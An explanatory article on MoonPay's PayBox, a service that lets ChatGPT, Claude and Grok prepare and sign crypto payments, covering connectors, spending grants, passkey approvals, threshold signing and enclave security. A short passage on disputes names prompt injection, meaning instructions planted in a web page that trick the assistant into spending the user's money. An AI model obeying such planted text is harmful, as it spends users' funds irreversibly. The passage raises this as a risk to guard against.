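# MoonPay's PayBox: crypto payments from ChatGPT and Claude

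## What MoonPay launched in July 2026

PayBox is a payment service that lets a person spend money by typing a request to an AI chatbot. MoonPay, a crypto payments company, opened it on 29 July 2026 to users of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Once a user has connected it, the chatbot can act on requests such as "Onramp $100 into PYUSD" or "Book a dinner reservation tonight". MoonPay (2026) gave both examples in its launch release, along with requests to swap the PYUSD for another token, SOL, and to bridge money to a blockchain called Robinhood Chain. The chatbot prepares the transaction, which goes through once the user approves it with a passkey (a login credential that stays on the user's device and unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN). Users can also let the chatbot spend without approving each payment, within limits they set beforehand.

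### What the requests mean

A blockchain is a record of who owns which digital tokens. Many computers maintain it together, whereas a bank keeps its own records. Each owner's tokens are recorded at an address, and moving them requires a signature made with that address's private key, which is a secret number. The network checks that the signature is valid but doesn't check who made it, so anyone who can sign with the key, including a thief, can move the tokens. A wallet is software that manages private keys and signs transactions with them.

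A crypto exchange that keeps its customers' keys has custody of their money, much as a bank does, so the customers depend on its honesty and solvency. The provider of a non-custodial wallet holds neither the funds nor a usable copy of the key. MoonPay describes PayBox as non-custodial because, it says, the system splits each key among several machines and no single party ever has the whole key.

To "onramp" $100 into PYUSD means to pay $100 in ordinary money and receive PYUSD, a stablecoin that PayPal offers. A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. A user who swaps PYUSD for SOL, the token of the Solana blockchain, exchanges it for a token whose value may rise or fall. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking tokens on the first and issuing equivalents on the second. Another of MoonPay's samples, "Maximize yield using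 Aave", refers to a lending service in decentralised finance, or DeFi. DeFi services run as programs on a blockchain and let people lend and trade without a bank or broker.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through other software. ChatGPT acts as an agent when it prepares a swap, but not when it explains what Solana is. It reaches PayBox through a connector, which lets a chatbot call an outside service.

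The dinner reservation differs from the other requests because it involves a seller. PayBox can pay any seller that accepts x402, an open standard that lets software pay for things over the web, usually in stablecoins. The Block's *MoonPay launches PayBox, an AI payment vault for ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) lists the services that worked at launch: AgentRes.dev for restaurants, BRIJ.fi for flights and Purch.xyz for shopping. All three are probably little known outside the crypto industry.

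### MoonPay's earlier agent products

MoonPay started in 2019. It mainly sells crypto for ordinary money, and for a long time did so through a checkout window inside other companies' apps. In a May 2026 release, MoonPay (2026) reported more than 30 million customers in 180 countries and more than 500 business customers. It also reported holding New York's special licence for crypto firms, money transmitter licences across the United States, and authorisation under the European Union's crypto regulation. By the PayBox release in July, it had 1,700 business customers. Acquisitions may explain part of the increase, since Fortune (2026) counted six between the start of 2025 and early May 2026.

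PayBox followed a quick series of MoonPay products for AI agents. On 24 February MoonPay (2026) launched MoonPay Agents, later called MoonAgents, which gave an agent a non-custodial wallet on the user's own computer and let it trade, swap and move tokens. Developers installed the tool and ran it from a terminal. In its instructions for using the tool with Claude, MoonPay warned that Claude could by default execute trades without asking each time. To check trades manually, users had to attach a Ledger, a small hardware device that holds keys and requires physical confirmation.

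The Open Wallet Standard followed a month later, on 23 March. It is a set of open-source rules and code for how agents hold keys and sign transactions across blockchains. MoonPay (2026) named contributors including PayPal, Circle, the Ethereum Foundation and the Solana Foundation.

MoonPay's most important purchase for PayBox was Sodot, an Israeli company whose software manages private keys for other crypto firms. When MoonPay (2026) announced the purchase on 28 April, it planned to make Sodot the foundation of MoonPay Institutional, a new business for banks, asset managers and exchanges. PayBox gives ordinary users a technology that MoonPay bought to serve institutions. In April, MoonPay said Sodot had secured over $50 billion "in transactions", but in July it said Sodot secured more than $50 billion "in assets". A firm can process $50 billion in transactions over several years while holding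 far less at any one moment. The July wording is more flattering, and MoonPay's April announcement does not support it.

MoonPay launched the MoonAgents Card, a virtual Mastercard debit card, on May 1, according to Blockchain.News' *MoonPay Flash News List*. MoonPay's *MoonAgents* page describes an agent using the card to spend a stablecoin balance wherever shops take Mastercard. MoonPay also bought Dawn Labs, an AI trading startup. Its founder, Neeraj Prasad, became chief engineer of MoonPay Labs and did much of the work of explaining PayBox to the public.

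In late May, a MoonPay app appeared in ChatGPT. It offered more than 100 cryptocurrencies on over 30 blockchains, according to Lee, a reporter at Digital Today. EMARKETER's *MoonPay lands in ChatGPT's App Store for crypto transactions* explains that users told ChatGPT what to buy and received a link to MoonPay's platform, where they paid by card, digital wallet or bank transfer. BeInCrypto's *Can You Buy Crypto Inside ChatGPT?* also notes that ChatGPT only helped buyers start the purchase and did not act as a wallet, custodian or payment processor.

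On 3 June MoonPay (2026) released the MoonAgents Desktop App, which gave the February tool an easier interface so that people could use it with Claude or with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without opening a terminal. The app is separate from PayBox, which came out eight weeks later.

PayBox does two things that the May app did not. It keeps a wallet attached to the conversation, so the chatbot can prepare the whole transaction and the user only has to approve it. The May app could start a crypto purchase but then had to send the buyer elsewhere to finish it. PayBox also handles what comes after the purchase (swapping, bridging, lending, paying a restaurant). The MoonAgents tools could already do much of this, but only for people willing to install software on a computer.

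### The launch

Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, first reported the launch on 23 July and gave 28 July as the opening date, but PayBox went live on 29 July. Users add the connector in ChatGPT or Claude, open a PayBox account, register a passkey, and create a wallet or import an existing one. MoonPay's *PayBox FAQs* state that users don't need a MoonPay account and that the service is available everywhere except in sanctioned countries. Users who fund the wallet with a bank card instead of crypto they already own must pass MoonPay's identity check once. The launch release describes paying sellers by card, but the FAQs list support for payment cards as still to come.

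The release lists eight blockchains: Solana, Ethereum, Hyperliquid, Tempo, Base, Robinhood Chain, Arbitrum and Polygon. All except Solana run programs written for Ethereum, so a wallet that can sign for one of those seven needs little change to sign for the others. Bitcoin is not on the list, although the May app sold it. About a month later, The Paypers' *MoonPay brings PayBox payments to Grok AI* listed the same eight networks, with others still in preparation.

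In its launch release for PayBox, MoonPay credits Sodot's technology and does not mention the Open Wallet Standard. Solana Compass, a trade site, calls PayBox the consumer product built on that standard, but this is probably wrong. MoonPay does say on its MoonAgents page that MoonAgents uses the standard.

The stronger reason for doubt is that the two designs handle the private key differently. The Block's *MoonPay releases open-source cross-chain wallet standard for AI agents* says that software using the Open Wallet Standard stores the key in encrypted form, decrypts it briefly to sign, and then wipes it from memory. The complete key therefore exists in one place for a moment, which MoonPay says never happens when PayBox signs. The confusion may come from The Block's launch report, which says that PayBox "builds on" a series of MoonPay projects, including the standard. That is a fair description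 of the company's history. PayBox may borrow some of the standard's conventions, such as how an agent addresses a wallet, but nothing in the launch release suggests this, and the part that protects the money comes from Sodot.

### What followed, up to December 2026

Prasad had told The Block at launch to expect more AI platforms within a month, and within the same month token swaps, trading in perpetual futures and tools for managing liquidity. (The mention of swaps is odd, since MoonPay's own release offered them from the first day. Perhaps it meant swaps through more trading venues.)

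Crypto loans came first, on 27 August, when MoonPay connected PayBox to Kamino, a large lending service on Solana. MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Kamino, Bringing Onchain Lending to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) gives "borrow against my SOL" as a sample request. Crowdfund Insider's *MoonPay Adds Kamino to PayBox, Letting ChatGPT and Claude Manage Solana Lending* reports that the feature is not available in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union or Australia, and that MoonPay had given no date for a wider release.

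Unlike a swap, a loan of this kind also needs monitoring after the user opens it. Suppose a user puts up $1,000 of SOL as collateral and borrows 600 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, from a lender that limits debt to 75% of the collateral's value. (These figures are illustrative.) If SOL falls by 20%, the collateral is worth $800 and the debt reaches the limit. If SOL falls further, outsiders known as liquidators can repay some of the debt and take part of the collateral in return. A user can open such a position by typing one sentence into a chat, but as Crowdfund Insider notes, the chat doesn't remove the risk.

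On 31 August, two days after Prasad's month ended, PayBox became available in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported this as a launch inside Grok. However, according to MoonPay's instructions in *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026), users have to add PayBox themselves. They open Grok's connector settings, choose a custom connector, enter the name PayBox and the address of MoonPay's server, and sign in. Anyone can add a service to Grok this way, so the launch is not evidence that xAI examined or endorsed PayBox.

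PayBox next added a link to Sunrise, a service for bringing tokens onto Solana and trading them there, on 8 September. Users can tell the chatbot to buy or sell a token or to set a target price for it. MoonPay's *PayBox Adds Sunrise, Bringing Staking, Swapping, and Liquidity Access* (2026) cautions that such orders may not go through, depending on the market.

Perpetual futures are contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. People usually trade them with borrowed money, so a small price move can wipe out their stake. MoonPay's announcements for Kamino, Grok and Sunrise do not mention them, and the Sunrise announcement came ten days after Prasad's deadline. PayBox has supported Hyperliquid, a blockchain known mainly for trading these contracts, from the start, but a wallet that can hold funds there does not by itself let a chatbot open and manage a futures position. On this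 record, MoonPay had not kept the promise by September, and nothing in its later extensions shows that it has done so since.

The newest addition appears to be for shopping. On 30 October, Pincovski (2026) reported that Whop, an online marketplace for digital products, had joined PayBox Markets to let AI agents make purchases. The name suggests a group of sellers that agents can buy from, which PayBox would need to be more than a trading tool.

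### What is in dispute

MoonPay's security claims mostly concern the theft of keys. The specialists quoted in *MoonPay Lets ChatGPT, Claude Move Crypto* worry more that an AI will make the wrong financial decision even when the keys are safe. The most serious open question about PayBox is whether someone can trick the assistant into spending the money, for example by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

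Roberts wrote before the launch that it was unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases. MoonPay's FAQs warn that nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction once it has been sent to the network.

It is also unclear how many people want to pay this way. Roberts described purchases by AI agents as growing fast but still a tiny share of online commerce, and most consumers have never heard of MoonPay.

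## How a chat request becomes an approved transaction

When a user types "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" into ChatGPT or Claude, the chatbot turns the sentence into a structured request and sends it to PayBox. PayBox checks the request against rules the user set earlier, then either signs the transaction or waits for the user's passkey. Nothing reaches the blockchain before this step is complete. OpenAI and Anthropic document the chatbot's part of the process. Almost all the information about PayBox's part comes from MoonPay's own help pages and contract, and outsiders have hardly tested whether the software works as described.

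### Connecting the chatbot

The connector runs on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created to let AI applications use outside tools and data. A company that wants chatbots to use its service runs an MCP server, which supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool and sends the server its inputs. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the model reads like any other text.

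According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude's calls come from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user runs Claude on a laptop. PayBox therefore needs proof of which customer each call concerns. It gets this through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a person at another. The chatbot sends the user to PayBox's own sign-in page, so it never sees the user's login. Once the user has signed in and agreed, PayBox gives the chatbot a token, a long string of characters that the chatbot attaches to each later call.

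According to *PayBox*, MoonPay's main help page for the product, users should create a PayBox account, with its passkey and wallet, before they open the chatbot's settings. MoonPay says the most common set-up problem is that people look for PayBox inside Claude or ChatGPT first.

In Claude, the user opens Settings, then Connectors, and chooses "Add custom connector". They name it PayBox, paste in the address of MoonPay's server, click Connect and sign in. They also have to turn the connector on from the "+" menu in each conversation where they want it. Anthropic's free plan allows one custom connector, so free users who add PayBox can't add another. Before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that users would search for PayBox in Claude's Connectors menu. Instead, they paste in an address, a method Anthropic provides for services it has not verified.

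MoonPay's instructions for ChatGPT take longer. The user has to use a web browser, turn on Developer mode under Settings and Security, open Plugins, browse the plugins, click the plus sign and choose "New plugin". They then enter the name and server address and set the authentication to OAuth. These steps are probably out of date. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, users can now choose "Add custom MCP server" from the Plugins page without turning on Developer mode, if they tick a box accepting a risk warning. The last step in OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* is to install the new plugin, start a conversation and type @ to select it.

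Some ChatGPT subscribers may be unable to go past this step. A swap is a "write" action because it changes something, while checking a balance only reads data. According to OpenAI's help page, only Business, Enterprise and Education customers can use write actions through custom servers, and Pro subscribers are limited to reading. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* includes Plus and Pro among the plans with both read and write access. If both documents are current, Plus and Pro subscribers can make swaps only through Developer mode, which would explain why MoonPay still sends users through it.

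People who would rather avoid connectors can install PayBox Desktop, an app that comes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents.

### From a sentence to a request

The chatbot now has to make the request exact. PYUSD exists on more than one blockchain, so the chatbot has to find out which one holds the user's PYUSD. One swap is enough if it is on Solana, but if it is on Ethereum, the money also has to cross a bridge. In the Solana case, the chatbot calls a PayBox tool with details such as the wallet, the amount to sell, the token to buy and the exchange program to use.

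The chatbot may ask for permission before it sends the tool call. In Developer mode, ChatGPT by default asks the user to confirm each write action, and the user can open the call to see exactly what it contains. Claude has similar prompts, with an "Always allow" option. Users can also block individual tools, for instance by letting Claude read balances but blocking any tool that submits transactions. In Claude's Research mode, however, which investigates a question at length, Claude can call connector tools without asking.

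These controls are part of the chatbot and determine only whether the request goes to PayBox. PayBox then applies its own rules, whatever the user clicked in the chat.

In PayBox, each AI agent has an identity called an agent client. According to MoonPay's *How agent connections work in PayBox*, a user might have one agent client for a trading bot and another for a personal assistant, each with its own permissions and record. MoonPay advises against letting two agents share a client, because revoking it would cut off both.

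An agent proves its identity with a client key, which works like a password. Anyone who obtains the key can make requests as that agent, but only within the agent's permissions. The set-up steps for ChatGPT and Claude don't include pasting in a client key, so the OAuth token presumably identifies them instead.

### The grant

PayBox next compares the swap with the grant, the set of rules the user chose for this agent client. The table lists the grant's fields with illustrative values, which follow MoonPay's advice to start with one wallet and a low limit.

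| Field | What the user decides | Sample grant |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets and other credentials | Which stored wallets, cards or secrets the agent may use | One Solana wallet holding 300 PYUSD and $10 of SOL |
| Operations | Whether the agent may sign transactions, request payment tokens or read secrets | Sign transactions only |
| Spending limit | How much the agent may spend | $50 |
| Merchants | Which sellers the agent may pay | None |
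| Chains | Which blockchains the agent may use | Solana |
| Contracts | Which programs on the blockchain the agent may call | One exchange's swap program |
| Approval mode | When PayBox must ask the user | Approve above limit |

The contracts field also limits the kinds of transactions an agent can make, because swaps and loans on a blockchain are both calls to programs. An agent that can call only one exchange's swap program cannot open a loan of any size. It could still buy a worthless token on that exchange, because MoonPay's list has no separate field for which tokens an agent may buy.

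MoonPay also does not specify whether the spending limit applies to each transaction, each day or the life of the grant, so the surest limit is the amount of money in the wallet. If the spending limit applies to each transaction, an agent with the sample grant could convert all 300 PYUSD in six $50 swaps without asking for approval.

Any change to the grant requires a new passkey approval, so the agent cannot raise its own limit. MoonPay's software enforces the grant, while Solana would accept any transaction with a valid signature. Tempo, another blockchain that PayBox supports, can attach limits to the signing key instead. Tempo's *Authorize access keys* describes secondary keys that have a spending limit and an expiry date and can send transactions without repeated passkey prompts.

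### The approval modes

MoonPay's launch release named two approval modes, Always Ask and Autonomous. The help pages list three, as do MoonPay's *Terms of Use* dated 6 August, about a week after the launch.

"Always approve," the new name for Always Ask, requires the user to approve every operation. "Autonomous within policy" lets the agent act without asking, as long as it stays inside the grant. With "Approve above limit," PayBox carries out small operations automatically and asks the user about anything larger or outside the scope they defined. Under the sample grant, a $40 swap goes through at once, while the $100 swap waits for a passkey. A $40 swap on Base would also need approval, because the grant covers only Solana.

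In autonomous mode, the same $50 figure would instead be a ceiling, and PayBox would presumably refuse the $100 swap outright, since MoonPay rules out any action beyond the grant. The launch release describes Autonomous as letting the AI act within limits the user chose. That description could cover both of the looser modes, so MoonPay may have merged them to keep the announcement simple.

MoonPay's broadest security statements hold only for the strictest mode. In an explainer on how AI agents pay, MoonPay writes that every authorisation is a passkey approval for a single action, and that someone who broke into the user's AI account could request transactions but not approve them. In the other two modes, PayBox carries out requests within the limits without a passkey, including an intruder's. MoonPay acknowledges in the explainer that a careless limit creates a real risk, and it recommends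 starting in the strictest mode.

### What the user sees and signs

Because $100 is above the sample limit, PayBox creates a pending approval, tells the chatbot that the request is waiting, and sends the user a notification on their phone or in the browser. If the user doesn't respond, the request times out and the chatbot cannot go ahead with it.

The approval screen shows the agent client making the request, the credential it would use, the destination and when the request expires. For a wallet operation, it also shows the blockchain, the contract, the function and the value. The user in this example would see Solana, the exchange program, its swap function and an amount of PYUSD.

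MoonPay's list doesn't include how much SOL the user will get. MoonPay says in the explainer that users see the fees before approving, but it doesn't mention the exchange rate there either. Rates move between the quote and the trade, so exchanges commonly let traders set a minimum amount to receive. That minimum is probably the most useful number the screen could show for a swap.

The user approves with the passkey. When they registered it, their device created a pair of linked numbers, a private one that stays on the device and a public one that PayBox stores. The private number can make signatures, and the public number can only check them. This pair is separate from the wallet's private key and does not itself sign the blockchain transaction. The approval then works as follows:

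1. PayBox sends the device a challenge, a random string that it has not used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the website making the request, and the device prompts for a fingerprint, face or PIN.
3. The device signs the challenge and the website address together with the private number.
4. PayBox checks the signature with the public number, and confirms that the address is its own and that nobody has used the challenge before.

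The website address protects against imitation. A fake PayBox page cannot collect a signature that the real PayBox would accept.

A signature on a random challenge shows only that the user was present. To make it an approval of this particular swap, PayBox has to tie the challenge to the operation. It could record which challenge goes with which request, or it could compute the challenge from the operation as *c* = *H*(*operation*, *r*). Here *r* is a random number and *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing 100 PYUSD to 1,000 would then produce a different *c*, and the old signature would no longer match. The advantage of the second method is that the signature itself is evidence of what the user approved. MoonPay says that each approval covers one exact operation and expires after use, but it has not described the method.

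Under either method, a thief can't reuse a copied approval, because PayBox accepts each challenge only once. The agent can't alter the swap after submitting it either. Changing the amount, destination, contract or function requires a new request.

"Exact" probably refers to the details on the screen, not the finished transaction. An ordinary Solana transaction references a recent block and expires if the network does not process it within a minute or two. If a user responds ten minutes after the notification arrives, a transaction prepared beforehand would already have expired. PayBox most likely ties the approval to the listed details and builds the transaction afterwards.

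### The signature and the broadcast

After the user approves, several machines jointly produce the wallet's signature without assembling its private key. MoonPay can still stop the swap at this stage. Its terms allow it to screen wallets and destination addresses and decline to sign, at its discretion and without notice.

PayBox can then broadcast the signed transaction to Solana, or return the signature to the agent and leave the broadcast to other software. The network checks the signature and runs the exchange program, which takes the PYUSD and pays out the SOL in a single transaction. If either transfer fails, neither takes effect, though the user may still pay a network fee. After a broadcast, the chatbot receives a transaction hash, which anyone can use to look up the swap on the public record.

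Solana charges its fee in SOL, so a user whose wallet holds only PYUSD may be unable to make this swap into SOL. MoonPay's help page recommends keeping a small amount of each network's own token for fees. It also suggests checking that balance when the chatbot can see the wallet but a request won't go through.

### Passwords and other secrets

PayBox can also store what MoonPay calls secrets, including passwords, identity documents and API keys, which are codes that one program uses to access another. Secrets get weaker protection than wallets. An agent can use a wallet without having its key, because it needs only a signature for each transaction. But to log in to a website with a password, the agent generally needs the password itself, so PayBox gives it the raw password.

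Under MoonPay's contract, the output may be a short-lived access token or, where the grant permits it, the raw secret. The help pages describe only the release of the raw secret. In both, MoonPay warns users to store only secrets they are willing to share with their agents.

A user can require approval before PayBox releases a secret, and the approval screen shows which secret it is and whether the agent would receive it raw. But the approval covers only the handover. After that, the agent has the secret in its conversation and can use it again without going through PayBox. If the secret is the password to a brokerage account, the grant's spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent does there.

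A seed phrase is a list of words from which wallet software can recompute private keys. Storing one this way would be especially bad because it would give the agent the means to rebuild the wallet key that PayBox withholds from it.

### Cutting off an agent and checking what it did

A user can revoke a single agent client from the PayBox dashboard, which disables its client key without affecting the user's other agents. The kill switch in the account settings cuts off every agent client at once, and MoonPay's support staff can freeze the account while the user investigates. Removing the connector from ChatGPT or Claude ends only that chatbot's link. The kill switch is safer if the user suspects that someone has stolen a client key but doesn't know which one.

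Revoking the agent's access does not erase a password it has already read, so the user has to change that password on the service it belongs to. Revocation also cannot undo a swap that has reached the network. In its explainer, MoonPay suggests asking of any payment product what happens to a transaction already in progress when the user revokes access. Its only answer for PayBox is that revocation is instant.

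PayBox also logs every request, approval, denial, timeout and issued credential. MoonPay describes the log as append-only, which means PayBox can add entries but not change or remove old ones. Users can read the log in the dashboard. MoonPay says they also receive the entries by email, which gives them a copy outside MoonPay's systems.

For the $100 swap, the log would show the agent client, wallet, contract, amount and outcome. It would not show why the chatbot made the request, because MoonPay cannot see what users type to their AI. If the user had asked for a $10 swap and ChatGPT requested $100, PayBox's log would show an ordinary request for $100, and the evidence of the mistake would be in the ChatGPT conversation.

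## MoonPay's case for leaving the keys with the user

An AI agent needs some way to reach a user's crypto before it can spend it. MoonPay argues that the obvious ways are all bad, because an agent that holds the private key can leak it, and a custodian that holds the money may lose it or refuse to return it.

MoonPay says existing products typically require users to hand over custody before an agent can act autonomously, but PayBox does not. It says no party can reach the funds in PayBox alone. A thief who breaks into one of the machines that share the key gets a fragment that cannot sign anything.

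MoonPay overstates the contrast with existing products. Its own MoonAgents tool already worked without a custodian, keeping the key on the user's computer, although anyone who took over the computer could probably take the key too. PayBox works from a chat window and keeps the key in pieces, which is an improvement if it works as MoonPay describes.

MoonPay also says that a company offering this kind of product is a custodian if it can move your funds without you, whatever it calls itself. Whether PayBox passes this test depends partly on the cryptography and partly on who runs the machines.

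### Splitting a secret

Secret sharing is the simplest way to divide a key. The example below uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. For example, 22 becomes 5 and −10 becomes 7.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three machines should be able to recover it. Cryptographers call this a 2-of-3 arrangement. A dealer picks a random number, here 5, and uses it as the slope of a line, *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. Each machine receives the height of the line at one point:

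- Machine 1 gets *f*(1) = 12.
- Machine 2 gets *f*(2) = 17, which becomes 0.
- Machine 3 gets *f*(3) = 22, which becomes 5.

The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two machines can work back to it:

- Machines 1 and 2 see the line change by 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. One step back from 12 is 7.
- Machines 2 and 3 see it rise by 5. Two steps back from 0 is −10, which is 7.
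- Machines 1 and 3 see it change by 5 − 12 = −7, or 10, over two steps, which makes 5 per step. One step back from 12 is again 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Machine 1's share shows that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1, but such a line exists for every possible secret. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 9, and if it were 4, the slope would be 8. All 17 possibilities remain equally likely. Real keys have more than 70 digits, so guessing one is infeasible.

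Secret sharing has two weaknesses, though, when the secret is a signing key. The first is that the machines have to reassemble the key to use it, so one computer briefly holds all of it. MoonPay's *What Is an MPC Wallet* gives this as the main reason to prefer multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines sign together without assembling the key. The second is that the dealer, who split the key, knew all of it.

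### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signing, the form of MPC that most such wallets use, removes both weaknesses. It needs no dealer, because each machine draws its own random line and sends every other machine one point on it. Each machine then adds up the points it has for its own position. The totals lie on a new line that no machine has seen, and the height of that line at zero is the private key. Zellic's *MPC Wallet Primer* describes key generation as by far the most important step in such a wallet.

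How the machines sign depends on the blockchain. Solana uses a signature type called EdDSA, which is fairly easy to divide. The signer picks a fresh random number *r* and computes

*s* = *r* + *c* × *k*

where *k* is the private key and *c* is a public number that depends on the transaction.

Machines 1 and 3 from the example can compute *s* with their shares, 12 and 5. Each first multiplies its share by a public weight that depends only on which machines take part. The weights here are 10 and 8. Machine 1 gets 10 × 12 = 120, which is 1 modulo 17, and machine 3 gets 8 × 5 = 40, which is 6. The two results add up to the key, 7, but each machine keeps its result private.

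Now let *c* be 4. Machine 1 picks the random number 5 and sends out 5 + 4 × 1 = 9. Machine 3 picks 9 and sends out 9 + 4 × 6 = 33, which is 16. Together that makes 25, or 8. A single signer who had the whole key and used the combined random number, 14, would have computed 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which is also 8. The signature is the same, and neither machine ever had the 7. Each machine's random number hides its share from anyone who sees what it sent. (Real protocols add checks against machines that cheat.)

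Ethereum and the other six blockchains that PayBox supports use ECDSA, which is harder to divide. Its formula is

*s* = (*z* + *p* × *k*) / *r*

where *z* is a fingerprint of the transaction and *p* is a public number that comes from *r*. The secret key is now divided by a secret random number, so the machines have to multiply two secrets that they hold only in pieces. If the pieces are *a*₁ and *a*₂ for one secret and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the other, the product is

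*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

Machine 1 can compute the first term and machine 2 the last, but each middle term needs a number from both. MPC protocols compute the middle terms without revealing either machine's number to the other.

This added complexity leaves room for mistakes. *TSSHOCK* (2023), a security study of MPC wallets, notes that threshold ECDSA is not straightforward to design. The researchers also published instructions for attacking such systems. Still, wallets that handle both signature types are not unusual. MetaMask's *MPC Architecture*, for example, lists support for both.

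The blockchain receives an ordinary signature in either case, so MPC wallets work on almost any network, but nobody can tell from the public record whether PayBox splits its keys. A multisig wallet, which requires signatures from several separate keys, typically shows that requirement on the blockchain.

MoonPay's statement that no complete key exists anywhere also has an exception. Users can import an existing wallet into PayBox, and that wallet's key was complete before the import. Silence Laboratories, which sells threshold-signing software, warns that imported keys lack the same guarantees and that users must destroy the original. A user who keeps the old wallet app on a phone still has a complete key there.

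### What the enclaves add

MoonPay says PayBox keeps the key shares in secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that is meant to hide data even from the people who operate the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it should get only scrambled data.

An enclave can also use remote attestation to prove to outsiders which program it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chip's maker has certified. A customer can then compare it with the fingerprint of the program they expected. Cregis (2026), a wallet vendor, writes that without attestation nobody can confirm that an enclave is what its operator says it is. Even with attestation, somebody has to read the program to check that it behaves well. MoonPay's launch release,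 help pages and terms do not offer users an attestation to check.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited a WhatsApp feature that relies on enclaves and concluded that they "aren't a silver bullet". In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves from Intel and AMD. For less than $1,000, an attacker can place a small device between a server's processor and its memory and watch or alter the encrypted traffic. Some of the attacks extracted attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine enclave. Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the hardware.

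For PayBox, this mainly matters if a data centre employee turns dishonest or a government seizes the servers, since a remote hacker can't attach a device to a memory slot. Splitting the key also helps, because breaking one enclave yields only one share, but how much it helps depends on where the machines are and whose chips they use. MPCVault's *Key Share Distribution* describes a wallet with one share on the user's device, one in an AMD enclave at Google and one in an Intel enclave at Microsoft, and all three must sign. A flaw in one maker's chips, or a dishonest employee at one cloud company, would expose only one share. If PayBox's enclaves all use the same chip in the same building, one break-in could expose several.

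### Sodot and its audits

Ido Sofer, Shalev Keren, Matan Hamilis and Elichai Turkel founded Sodot, the supplier of PayBox's key software, in 2023. Its clients included eToro and BitGo when MoonPay bought it for an undisclosed price. The $100 million in the headline of Bloomberg's *Crypto Firm MoonPay Bets $100 Million for Institutional Push* (2026) may cover other parts of the new institutional business as well as the purchase of Sodot.

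Users can't inspect the software, so outside audits are important evidence. Sodot's *Key Infrastructure That Breaks Limitations* lists audits of its cryptography code by two security firms, Trail of Bits in September 2024 and NCC Group in September 2025. The Paypers' *MoonPay acquires Sodot and launches institutional platform* adds a third auditor, Halborn. None of this information comes from the auditors, so the audits remain unconfirmed. They may well have happened, since Trail of Bits publishes only the reports that its clients clear for release, and clients may keep even good reports private.

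A published report would show what the auditors looked at and what they found. Trail of Bits' *Silence Laboratories Silent Shard* (2024) covers a similar threshold-signing product. In five weeks, the reviewers found 15 issues and rated two as high severity. In one of those two, communication channels between the machines could reuse numbers meant for a single use. In another issue, rated medium, the software did not enforce a check of the proofs that machines exchange during key generation.

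The two audits on Sodot's list that have dates also came before PayBox, the later one by ten months. An audit of Sodot's cryptography would not cover the software MoonPay built around it, which stores the grants, checks passkeys and controls when the machines may sign. Sodot also lists SOC 2 reports by the accounting firm EY, but these assess a company's internal controls rather than PayBox's code.

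### Who signs when the user is away

MoonPay's guide to MPC wallets advises readers to ask who holds the key shares and how many are needed to sign. MoonPay's launch release, help pages and terms answer neither question for PayBox. The release says only that the key is split across several enclaves. The terms warn that losing a "key share" can permanently lock users out, which suggests that users may hold a share, perhaps on their device.

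Autonomous mode gives a better clue, because PayBox then signs transactions while the user is asleep. The passkey can't take part, since, as Para's *Why Passkey-Only Wallets Will Fail* points out, a passkey does not sign without a person present. The user's phone probably doesn't take part either, since people can set up PayBox in a browser and MoonPay never tells them to leave a device running. So servers most likely hold enough shares to sign on their own. Sodot's software can work this way. In Sodot's *Vertex to Vertex Example*, two servers create a key and sign an Ethereum message without any user device.

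Sodot notes that two different entities can host those servers. If MoonPay runs one server for PayBox and an unrelated company runs the other, the mathematics guarantees that neither can sign without the other's cooperation. If MoonPay runs both, it can sign on its own, though a thief who breaks into only one server still can't.

The enclaves could still leave the user in control if the program inside each one used its share of the key only with the user's passkey approval, or under a grant the user had approved earlier with the passkey. MoonPay's staff then couldn't move the money, even if they controlled every server. This would be a sound design, provided that MoonPay can't quietly replace the program with one that skips the check. MoonPay has not explained to users whether PayBox works this way or who controls updates to the program.

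Other companies are more open about this. Circle's *Key Management* describes "user-controlled" wallets in which signing requires both of two key shares, and Circle hosts both machines that hold them. Circle calls them that because only the user can log in and approve a signature. So a wallet company can run every machine involved and still say the user is in control.

The PayBox contract fits such an arrangement. In it, the provider, a MoonPay group company called Launchpad Limited, says it cannot generate a valid signature without the user's authorisation. But MoonPay counts an autonomous grant as authorisation, so servers that sign by themselves within the grant would not break this promise. The launch release makes the stronger claim that no party can sign alone. That may be true, but MoonPay has not published enough for outsiders to confirm it.

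### The power to refuse

The provider can't sign alone, but the contract gives it the right to decline a signature. These terms are compatible because a party that can't sign by itself can still block everyone else.

If a wallet has *n* shares and needs *t* of them to sign, a party with *m* shares can sign alone when *m* is at least *t*. It can block all signatures when the remaining *n* − *m* shares are fewer than *t*. The table applies this to some common arrangements and leaves out any further rules in the software or the enclaves.

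| Arrangement | Shares with the provider | Can the provider sign alone? | Can the provider block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2-of-2, as at Circle | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2-of-3 | 1 | No | No |
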